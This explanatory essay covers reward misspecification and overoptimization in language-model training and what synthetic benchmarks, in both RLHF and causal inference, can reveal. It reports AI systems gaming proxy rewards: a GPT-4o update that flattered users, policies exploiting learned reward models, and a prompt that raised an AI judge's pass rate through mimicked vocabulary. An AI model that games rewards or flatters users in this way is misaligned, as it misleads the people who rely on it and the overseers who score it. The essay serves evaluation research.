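# What Synthetic Ground-Truth Benchmarks Can and Cannot Reveal About Reward Misspecification

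## Proxy rewards, true rewards and why researchers build an artificial truth

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The score is the reward, and the system's rule for choosing its next action or answer is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game, the rules supply the reward, since anyone can check who won. No rules define a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers train on a proxy reward, a substitute they can compute, and hope it tracks what they care about.

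A proxy reward never tracks the true reward perfectly. Reward misspecification means that the reward used in training differs from what the designers want, and the difference can do visible harm. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. Part of the update's reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models that this signal overpowered the primary rewards while the offline benchmarks looked good, and that OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. In hindsight the reward was plainly wrong, but it is much harder to establish how wrong it was, and from what point in training, because nobody has a list of the true scores.

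One line of research avoids the difficulty by choosing a gold reward and treating it as correct by definition. Researchers optimize the policy using only an imperfect proxy for the gold reward, and track how the gold reward changes. A gold reward that comes from a learned model or a program instead of human judgment is a synthetic ground truth.

### From comparisons to a score

For chatbots the usual proxy is a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train a language model with one added output, a single number, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as

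P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers must align two models' scales before comparing their scores.

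Lambert's *Lecture 2* calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". An experimenter who already knows the scores can also use it in reverse to simulate votes, some of which will go against the scores. Those votes are one form of label noise, the general term for preference labels that disagree with the gold reward.

Researchers usually check a finished reward model by measuring its static accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed test set where it picks the preferred answer. This check happens before anyone optimizes against the model, so it can miss problems that arise during optimization.

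### Two ways to optimize against a proxy

Best-of-n is the simpler method and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the system more likely to find answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The method can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a web-browsing question-answerer for which best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning.

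Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round of training, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have usually subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from its starting point, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit this penalty.

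The standard measure of that drift is the KL divergence. For each answer the optimized policy gives, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these values. It is zero for an unchanged policy, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the founding experiment with a learned gold reward, computes the divergence for best-of-n from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of roughly 60,000, but reinforcement learning routinely gets that far. In OpenAI's summarization work, the true objective typically began to fall at around that point. KL is only loosely a distance, and it counts all movement away from the starting policy, whether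 or not that movement is useful.

### Five answers

A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose that a policy can give five answers, A to E, all equally likely, with these scores:

| Answer | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 0 |

The proxy is right about the first four and badly wrong about E. Now draw n different answers at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. E wins the four that contain it, D wins three, C two and B one, so the mean gold reward is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 2.5. The same counting fills in the rest:

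| n | Chance of returning A / B / C / D / E | Mean proxy | Mean gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 / 10 / 20 / 30 / 40% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 / 10 / 30 / 60% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 20 / 80% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 100% | 5.0 | 0 | 1.61 |

(KL rises faster here than the formula above gives, because the draws come without replacement from a pool of only five.)

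A little selection helps because it mostly removes A and B, but more selection increasingly picks E. Someone who saw only the proxy column would report steady progress to a perfect score. Static accuracy would give little warning either. The proxy correctly orders six of the nine pairs whose gold scores differ, and all three errors involve E. Real experiments apply the same arithmetic to much larger pools. OpenAI describes drawing one batch of answers and averaging over every subset of size n, which gives the whole curve without new sampling for each n.

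### Overoptimization and reward hacking

From n = 2 onwards, the table shows overoptimization, with the gold reward falling while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. As Lambert explains, an overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even for new prompts, so the problem is the proxy itself.

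Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what was intended. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, but they are not equivalent. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without changing quality. In one of Wahi's cases, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the reasoning in a system's answers from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects did not change, so this was reward hacking without a decline in true quality.

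Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore adds two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting policy, because otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. For example, optimizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but it would not count as hacking. Second, the true reward must fall below the starting policy's level, because a mediocre result does not prove an exploit.

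In the five-answer case, the correlation is positive, about 0.2, and the mean gold reward drops below its starting value of 2.2 at n = 3, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition applies from there. If answer E had a gold score of 2 instead of 0, the mean gold reward would be 2.6, 3.3, 3.1, 2.6 and 2.0 for n = 1 to 5. Overoptimization would still begin after n = 2, but the mean gold reward would not fall below its starting value until n = 5. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking differently, as any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Hacking rates from two papers can't be compared without checking which definition each paper used.

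*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines misspecification more strictly, as a reward's failure to preserve the true order of preference among answers. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong scores but does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly.

### Why not simply ask people?

Human judgment is the obvious standard, and often the best one available for a single final comparison, but tracing a curve takes many more comparisons. Measuring a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, so measuring ten points on a curve for each of ten reward models would take 250,000. Gao and colleagues say they avoided human labels because the effects are small and fitting a trend takes many measurements. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says a typical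 contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away.

A larger budget would not remove the noise in human labels. People's preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the interface frames the choice. On complex questions, their preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Labellers can also pick an answer that looks right but isn't. A human score is therefore also a proxy for what people want, though a better one than most.

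### Two kinds of synthetic truth

One substitute for human judges is a learned gold model, which is a large reward model trained on human choices. It labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the optimized policy's outputs. This suits open-ended text, where no program can compute quality, and it makes labels nearly free. Researchers still use this design four years after Gao and colleagues did. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained with votes on stories posted to Reddit.

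Such a model cannot show how far its own scores are from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), which takes all its labels from a synthetic oracle, likewise warns that its reported errors are relative to the oracle and "should not be read as departures from human judgment".

The other substitute is a programmed true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow of many human-driven ones. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, and the simulator can compute both exactly, as often as needed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) assembled nine such pairings of an environment with a faulty reward. Other designers also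 plant a loophole that lets an agent earn proxy reward without doing the task.

A programmed truth has no hidden errors of its own, so a measured fall in the policy's true reward is a real one. But it limits researchers to tasks whose success a few lines of code can check, and misspecification is easiest to avoid in practice on those tasks. Some studies use both code and a language model to determine the truth. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* always rewards the correct answer in its multiple-choice setting, while most of its other measurements rely on judgments by GPT-5.

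With either kind, the experimenters choose the whole data-generating process: the rules that produce the simulated data, including the true answer.

### Four claims, and the evidence each needs

How much those choices matter depends on what the experiment is meant to support.

The easiest claim to prove is that a failure can happen. One clean case is enough, provided that a reasonable person would call a drop in the gold reward a failure. The five answers above already prove that best-of-n can ruin the result under a positively correlated proxy. A realistic case would be more interesting, but the proof does not require one.

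To support a claim about how the failure grows, researchers need measurements at many levels of optimization and with several proxies, because the shape of the curve can depend on where the experimenter put the error. Wahi works through an exact example with five outputs, one true reward and two proxies. When the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy's largest error is on the most common output, the true reward falls from the start. The true reward can also drop abruptly, as it did in four of the nine pairings in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* once the policy became capable enough.

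To show which remedy works best, an experiment must rank the remedies correctly, which it can do even if every gold score is off by the same amount. But the ranking must hold when the gold model, labels or proxy errors change. The danger is that a remedy wins because it resembles the gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the gold model and the competing proxies all belong to the Qwen3 family, and the paper concedes that part of the measured advantage could reflect similarity to the gold model rather than human preference.

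Constructed examples cannot show how often the failure happens in real training, because they are not sampled from real training runs. The hacking rate in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* covers only test examples in which hacking is possible. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it does not show how common such examples are elsewhere. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" by AI systems, makes the related complaint that researchers infer a tendency from striking single episodes without measuring how likely such episodes are to recur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

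Claims about how often a model misbehaves need realistic traffic and a later check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) illustrates this for finished models. The developer takes de-identified conversations from earlier deployments, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. The developer can then state an expected rate before release and later compare it with the rate users encounter.

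## What causal inference learned from simulated competitions

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a treatment or policy does, have long tested their methods on data with a known, made-up effect. When they went back and examined those tests, they found that some well-known results depended on a formula someone had written years earlier for another purpose.

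### Why the true effect has to be simulated

A premature baby might receive specialist child care. Let Y(1) be the child's later test score with the care and Y(0) the score without it. The effect of the care on this child is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because the child either gets the care or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A researcher who builds an image classifier can count its errors on labelled pictures set aside for testing, but no dataset of real patients includes Y(1) − Y(0) as a label.

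A randomized trial solves the problem for averages. When chance decides who gets the treatment, the two groups are otherwise alike, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. In an observational study, doctors, parents or circumstances decide instead. The analyst then has to adjust for confounders, which are variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. Many analysts also want to know who benefits most. Their target is the conditional average treatment effect,

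τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which is the mean effect among people with characteristics x. Even a trial usually offers only a noisy, indirect check on an estimate of τ(x).

Developers of new methods therefore test them on simulated data. They write one formula for the outcome with treatment and another for the outcome without it, and generate both outcomes for every person. They give the method only one of the two outcomes for each person and score its estimates against the known difference. In a semi-simulated benchmark, the people's characteristics come from a real study and the rest is simulated.

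### Thirty methods and 7,700 data sets

The inventor of a method often also writes the simulation that tests it. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, explain how this can mislead even when everyone means well. Inventors know more about tuning their own method than about tuning its rivals. They may pick a measure that happens to suit their method, and they tend to simulate data like the data that inspired it. To separate the two roles, Dorie and colleagues ran a competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference, in which the organizers made the data and other researchers supplied the methods.

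The people in the data were real participants in the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study of pregnant women and their children that ran from 1959 to 1974. The organizers imagined a study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ, and chose 58 variables that a researcher might plausibly adjust for, with complete records for 4,802 cases. They then simulated both the treatment and the outcome, using randomly generated combinations of polynomials, steps and exponentials. They varied how nonlinear these functions were, what share of people received the treatment, how much the treated and untreated groups overlapped, how many terms the treatment and outcome formulas had in common, and how much the effect differed from person to person. Of the 216 resulting combinations, they kept the 77 they found most interesting and generated 100 data sets for each.

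The competition compared thirty methods. Some entrants ran their own analyses on 20 of the data sets, and others submitted automatic programs, which the organizers ran on all 7,700. There was no public leaderboard and no chance to resubmit, so entrants could not tune their methods to the test.

The methods that did best fitted the outcome without assuming a straight line or any other simple shape. One of them, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Good point estimates did not guarantee accurate error bars. The 95% intervals from BART's original entry contained the true effect about 82% of the time.

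Dorie and colleagues also tested whether the best method changed with the setting, and found that good methods did well in nearly all settings. They split the variation in log error by source. Differences between methods accounted for 37% of it, while the interaction between method and setting, which would be large if different settings had different winners, accounted for less than 4%. Most of the rest was variation between data sets from the same setting.

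That is reassuring, but only for the range of settings in the competition. The organizers had excluded simple linear models as trivial, and ordinary regression already gives an unbiased answer in those cases. Some of the advantage of flexible methods therefore came from the choice of what to simulate. The choice was reasonable, since linear regression is already known to work on linear data, but a different choice could have shown a smaller advantage.

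### What the competition assumed away

The biggest simplification was ignorability, the assumption that the recorded variables include every confounder. All 7,700 data sets satisfied it, and the organizers told the entrants so. They saw no good alternative, because with real data they would not have known the true answer, and with hidden confounders in simulated data they would have had to invent a scientific context for the entrants to reason about.

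The journal *Statistical Science* published the results in 2019 with several comments. Hernán (2019), in *Comment*, agreed that the organizers had little choice, and argued that any such competition can therefore offer practitioners advice only about ideal conditions. Suppose that low birth weight does not affect IQ but is a marker of harmful events in the womb that do. If the data contain no variable for those events, every method will report an effect that does not exist. Other variables introduce bias when the analyst adjusts for them, and the analyst cannot distinguish them from confounders using the data alone. Missing data can also cause bias. If children without an IQ score are dropped from the data set, and both birth weight and the mother's IQ affect who is dropped, no method of analysis can detect the resulting bias. Including such cases in a competition would teach little, because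 every entrant would fail, but epidemiologists still have to deal with them, using their knowledge of the subject.

The organizers answered in *Rejoinder* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2019) that several widely used methods had done badly even in this idealized setting, where every confounder was recorded. This is a good reply because a simulation can more easily justify rejecting a method than recommending one. A method that succeeds under ideal conditions may still fail in a real study, but one that fails under them is unlikely to improve when some confounders are missing. The organizers also thought that later competitions could include hidden confounders and score entrants on how well they bounded the possible bias.

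In *Comment*, Zhao, Keele and Small (2019) asked whether the winning methods would succeed in practice, though they did not generally question the results. According to Dorie and colleagues, they argued that hidden confounding often does more damage than a badly fitted model, and that a clever study design matters more than the method of analysis. They likened simulations to test-tube experiments and preferred to check whether observational analyses could reproduce the results of real trials. The organizers largely agreed about confounding and design, but pointed out that a well-designed study still needs some method to estimate the effect, and that a comparison with one trial tests a method on only one data-generating process.

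In *Comment*, Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues (2019), who had entered the competition, proposed changes to its format. They recommended that organizers vary one feature of the simulation in small steps and watch how each method responds. They also recommended scoring each data-generating process separately, because an average over many can hide a method that excels on some of them. Their most ambitious proposal uses no simulated outcomes. Entrants would receive observational data and the protocol of a trial whose results were still unpublished, and independent assessors would later compare their estimates with the trial's results. Such a contest would test the whole analysis, including the choice of which variables to adjust for, but only on the few suitable trials under way at any time.

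### How one formula picked the winner

The danger of averaging was already present in the field's most popular benchmark. Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, took apart the IHDP benchmark, named after the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomized trial of specialist care for premature babies. The benchmark uses 25 real characteristics of 747 children. To imitate an observational study, its designer removed the treated children with nonwhite mothers, which left 139 treated children and 608 untreated ones. Two formulas supply the expected outcomes:

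- without treatment, μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)
- with treatment, μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here β is a list of weights, one for each characteristic. In every run of the simulation, each weight is 0 with probability 0.6, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with probability 0.1 each. A is a fixed offset, and ω is a constant chosen in each run so that the average effect on the treated children is 4.

On this benchmark, a 2017 paper reported an average error of 0.88 for its neural network, TARNet, and 3.8 for causal forest, a statistical method that has strong theoretical guarantees and has been used in real studies. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true effects. A gap that wide would normally be reason enough to choose TARNet. Curth and colleagues investigated its cause, because the methods differ in two ways. TARNet is a neural network, while causal forest is built from decision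 trees. TARNet also estimates the effect indirectly, by estimating both outcomes and subtracting one from the other, while causal forest estimates it directly.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over very unequal runs. When most of the weights are 0, the exponential is nearly flat and treatment helps every child by about the same amount. The effect varies much more between children when many weights are nonzero. For example, if two children have weighted sums xβ of 1 and 4, then ignoring the offset, their outcomes differ by 3 with treatment and by e⁴ − e, or about 52, without it. The treatment effects therefore differ by about 49 points. Across 100 runs, the standard deviation of the true effect ranged from 0.04 to 51.51.

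Errors grow with that spread, so a few extreme runs dominate the average. A method could have an error of 0.5 against another's 0.8 in 99 runs out of 100 and still have the higher average error (about 1.10 against 0.89) if its error in the last run were 60 against 10. Something like this happened on IHDP. The forests did better than the neural networks in runs with a small spread. They did worse in the extreme runs, mostly on the few children with the largest weighted sums, because a forest predicts by averaging similar cases and cannot follow an exponential beyond its training data. The extreme runs are also the least realistic, because in them the care does enormous harm to some children, which does not fit the original trial.

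Curth and colleagues then changed the formula for the outcome with treatment from μ₁(x) to μ₁(x) + μ₀(x). They kept μ₀, the children, their characteristics and the choice of who got treated the same. This reversed almost every conclusion about which method was better. Causal forest now did best throughout, the direct methods generally improved, and the neural networks no longer had a clear advantage.

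A short calculation explains why. An indirect method makes an error e₁ in the outcome with treatment and an error e₀ in the outcome without it, so its error in the effect is e₁ − e₀. Since (e₁ − e₀)² is never more than 2(e₁² + e₀²), the method's accuracy depends on the harder of the two outcome formulas. Some direct methods can do as well as if they had observed Y(1) − Y(0) for everyone, so for them only the difficulty of the effect itself matters. In the original benchmark the effect is

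τ(x) = xβ − ω − exp((x + A)β),

which contains the exponential and is no simpler than the outcomes. A direct method gains nothing from targeting it, and may lose something, because it works in two stages and errors can build up between them. In the altered benchmark both outcomes contain the exponential, but it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the effect is the straight line xβ − ω. Now the direct method has the easier job.

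There is no more reason to believe one version than the other. The original was one of several set-ups written to compare estimates of an average effect, and nobody meant it to be realistic. It became the standard because an influential paper used it and reviewers came to expect it. This can have lasting effects on research. In medicine, it is useful to separate variables that predict how a patient will fare regardless of treatment from those that predict how much treatment will help. In the IHDP formulas, every important variable does both, so a method designed to separate them scores poorly, and its inventors have trouble publishing it.

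Replacing the handwritten formulas with a model fitted to real outcomes would make the simulation more lifelike, but Curth and colleagues expect the resulting benchmarks to favour the algorithms most like the one that generated the data.

### Clues in the data and bias in the criterion

A simulated benchmark can also contain unintended clues to its answer. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) studied causal discovery, the task of working out from a table of measurements which variables cause which. The answer is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. The usual benchmark draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes every variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

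Variance accumulates along the arrows of a simulated causal graph. Suppose that A causes B and B causes C, with both weights equal to 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 for each variable. The variance of A is 1, that of B is 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and that of C is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Sorting the three variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning. To measure how often this works, Reisach and colleagues calculated the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. With typical settings for the weights and noise, the share averaged above 94%.

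Reisach and colleagues then built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that had seemed surprisingly good at finding the true graph. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the leading algorithms failed to recover the graph. In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units, and switching from metres to millimetres multiplies it by a million. Rescaling only partly fixes the benchmark, because the simulations also leave a pattern in the covariances that a method could exploit.

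Bias can also enter through the scoring. With real data the true effects are unknown, so a practitioner has to choose among estimators by a substitute criterion. One common kind of criterion is closeness to a separately fitted model of the effect. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, used simulations to check which estimators such criteria select. They found a tendency to select estimators that resemble the criterion, which they call congeniality bias. It showed most clearly when they counted only the cases in which the criterion led to the wrong choice. The bias arises because the criterion's model and an estimator can make the same mistake, and their agreement is then scored as accuracy.

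### Do the rankings hold on real data?

The most direct check is to run the same methods on simulated and real data and compare the rankings. Panagopoulos (2026) did this in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* with 19 estimators on 112 semi-simulated and five real benchmark instances. Individual effects are unknown in real data, so the comparison uses measures that need only the observed outcomes. One measure takes the fifth of people with the highest predicted benefit and compares the outcomes of those who were treated with those who were not.

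The two kinds of measure disagreed even on the same simulated data. The estimator with the smallest error in estimating the true individual effects ranked 13th, on average, by the top-fifth measure. Rankings under the same measure also changed between simulated and real data. A strategy called the X-learner and a neural network called DragonNet had the best average ranks on the semi-simulated sets, while two other strategies, the DR-learner and the R-learner, had the best on the real ones.

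Panagopoulos also examined an unusually well-matched pair of datasets, built from nearly 14 million records of online advertising. Both contain the same people and treatments, but one has real outcomes and the other has simulated ones. The ranking of methods partly transferred between them. Methods based on boosted decision trees did well on both, but the method that ranked first on the simulated outcomes, when scored against the true effects, tied for second on the real outcomes, when scored by the observable measures.

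Of the study's 117 instances, 100 are runs of IHDP, so the study is less broad than it sounds. The observable measures are also noisy on small samples. An IHDP test set has about 75 children, so the top fifth is only 15, of whom perhaps three received the treatment. Some of the disagreement on that benchmark must be chance. A change in ranking also does not prove that the simulation was wrong, because the real data cannot show which estimator recovered the true effects. Still, a developer who picked a method from the simulated rankings would often have picked one that looked mediocre on real data, by the only measures available there.

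### The case for simulating anyway

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of this criticism but still argue that synthetic experiments are indispensable. Only a simulation contains the true individual effects, which researchers need to measure the error in their estimates. A simulation also lets them change one thing at a time, which no collection of real data sets allows. Poinsot and colleagues object to bias only when nobody has noticed or recorded it, because a test that favours one method can still be informative to someone who knows that it does.

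Their main example is RealCause, a widely used tool that trains a generative model on real data and then produces realistic new data sets with a known effect. On one version of the IHDP data, they reproduced the small error in the average effect that RealCause's developers had published, 0.17 against a true effect of 4.02. When they repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds, the mean error rose to 0.38 and the worst was 1.77. When they kept one seed and used 100 versions of IHDP, the mean error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45, more than twice the effect in the original test. RealCause had looked accurate partly because of a lucky choice of seed and version. The ranking of methods was also unstable, and the best method under one seed or version could be among the worst under another.

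A second experiment by Poinsot and colleagues deliberately broke the assumptions of CausalNF, a neural method for estimating what would have happened under different conditions. CausalNF assumes that causes act through smooth, reversible functions, but breaking this assumption in one test hardly changed the errors. Another test used two causal models that produce identical observable data but different answers to the what-if questions, so no method could tell them apart. CausalNF's answers matched the same model every time and were badly wrong whenever the other was true. A theorem could have shown that the question had no unique answer, but it took a simulation to find out which answer CausalNF would give.

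They recommend that every synthetic study specify five things:

- the set of causal models it covers
- the questions it asks of them
- the training data
- the algorithm that generates the test cases
- the distribution of cases that this algorithm produces

Authors tend to leave out the last two, but any average over test cases depends on them, as the extreme IHDP runs show. Poinsot and colleagues also advise researchers to start simple, add one complication at a time, test methods outside the conditions they were designed for, and build shared evaluation platforms.

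Anyone who had varied the IHDP formulas in this way would have found the reversal much earlier. Disclosure alone would not have been enough for the simulated graphs, because their designers had published the distribution of the weights and still no one noticed the clue in the variances until someone tried a method that used only the variances. A deliberately crude baseline is therefore a useful addition to the list. Poinsot and colleagues admit that even a careful simulation cannot include features of the world that nobody has thought of, and they want real experiments alongside the synthetic ones.

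### From treatment effects to rewards

Each of these problems has a possible counterpart in experiments that optimize a policy against a proxy and score it with a gold reward:

| Problem | In causal inference | In a reward experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The generator favours a method | One added term in the IHDP formulas puts causal forest ahead of TARNet | A reward model does well because it shares an architecture or training data with the gold model |
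| An artefact reveals the answer | Variance rises from cause to effect | An incidental feature, such as the length of an answer, predicts the gold score |
| The hard part is assumed away | The data include every confounder | The gold reward is, by definition, what people want |
| The metric decides | A few extreme runs dominate the mean error | The winner depends on how far optimization has gone when the experimenter measures the gold reward |
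| The ranking fails to transfer | Different methods lead on real data | The best remedy under the gold reward is not the best according to people |

The analogy is weaker here because nobody can obtain the unobserved outcome in causal inference, whereas people can say which of two answers they prefer. An experimenter who has ranked several remedies with a gold model can pay people to judge a sample of the final answers and check whether the ranking holds. Those judgments contain errors, but they test transfer more directly than any test Panagopoulos could run.

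A learned gold model is also much harder to inspect than a formula. Curth and colleagues could see the exponential in the IHDP benchmark, work out which methods it would hurt, and cancel its influence on the effect with one extra term. Nobody can analyze a reward model with billions of parameters that way. The closest equivalent in causal inference is RealCause, which also learns its ground truth from real data, and whose rankings changed with the random seed. Programmed rewards are more like IHDP, because a researcher can inspect their rules, change one line, and rerun the experiment.

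## The standard gold-model experiment and its scaling laws

Many experiments with a learned gold model copy a design that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They measured how the gold reward rises and falls as optimization against a proxy continues, and found one formula that closely fit their data for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since seen the same rise and fall with different models and methods, but there is less evidence for the exact formulas.

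### The design

The experiment uses parts of InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions with human feedback. One part is a reward model with 6 billion parameters that had learned from human comparisons. Gao and colleagues made it the gold reward, and from then on no human judged any answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which has already learned from human-written demonstrations, gives pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts.
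2. The gold model scores both answers in a pair, and the one with the higher score always counts as preferred. This gives 100,000 comparisons with no label noise.
3. The researchers set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and train proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimize against each proxy, either with best-of-n or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update of the policy small.
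5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

Some of the choices made the curves cleaner. Gao and colleagues had tried sampling the labels from probabilities, but this gave noisier results. They also left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, because both performed close to chance and were off the trend.

To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. Noise-free labels record only which answer scored higher, not by how much, so the researchers also rescaled each proxy's scores to best match the gold model's probabilities. They made these adjustments after the runs, so the adjustments could not change which answers best-of-n had picked.

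The curves are smooth only because they average over many questions. On a single question, the gold score rises and falls as n increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

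### The two laws

The laws measure optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. With R for the gold reward, they are:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it.

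The gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd.

Suppose that α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning. (These are invented values.) The laws then give:

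| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.52 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | out of reach | 0.74 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.70 |

With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at n ≈ 1,400, and the whole gain would disappear only at an n of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning reaches nearly the same peak after almost nine times as much KL. Its curve is so flat around the peak that the gold reward is about the same at a KL of 25 nats as at 100.

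The location of the reinforcement learning peak is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β were 10% lower in both cases, the best-of-n peak would move from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak would move from 55 to 106 nats.

The reinforcement learning law also has a known defect. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues chose their final formulas after trying several candidates. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removed the defect but extrapolated substantially worse. Power laws need a third constant, and the best power-law fits were close to the logarithm anyway.

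### Why the run with n = 60,000 was a real test

The best evidence for the best-of-n law comes from data collected after the researchers had chosen the formula. They chose it using runs up to n = 1,000, where KL = log n − (n − 1)/n is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, where KL is 11.00 − 1.00, or 10.0 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. This is stronger evidence than the fit to the earlier runs, because the formula was chosen to fit those runs and the new data could have contradicted it.

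They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning law by fitting its constants to the low-KL part of each curve and predicting the rest. This is a weaker test because they chose the formula after seeing the complete curves.

The best-of-n prediction was also a smaller extrapolation than the increase in n from 1,000 to 60,000 suggests, because the law depends on d, which only grew from 2.4 to 3.2. Everything else stayed the same, including the gold model, the prompts and the policy.

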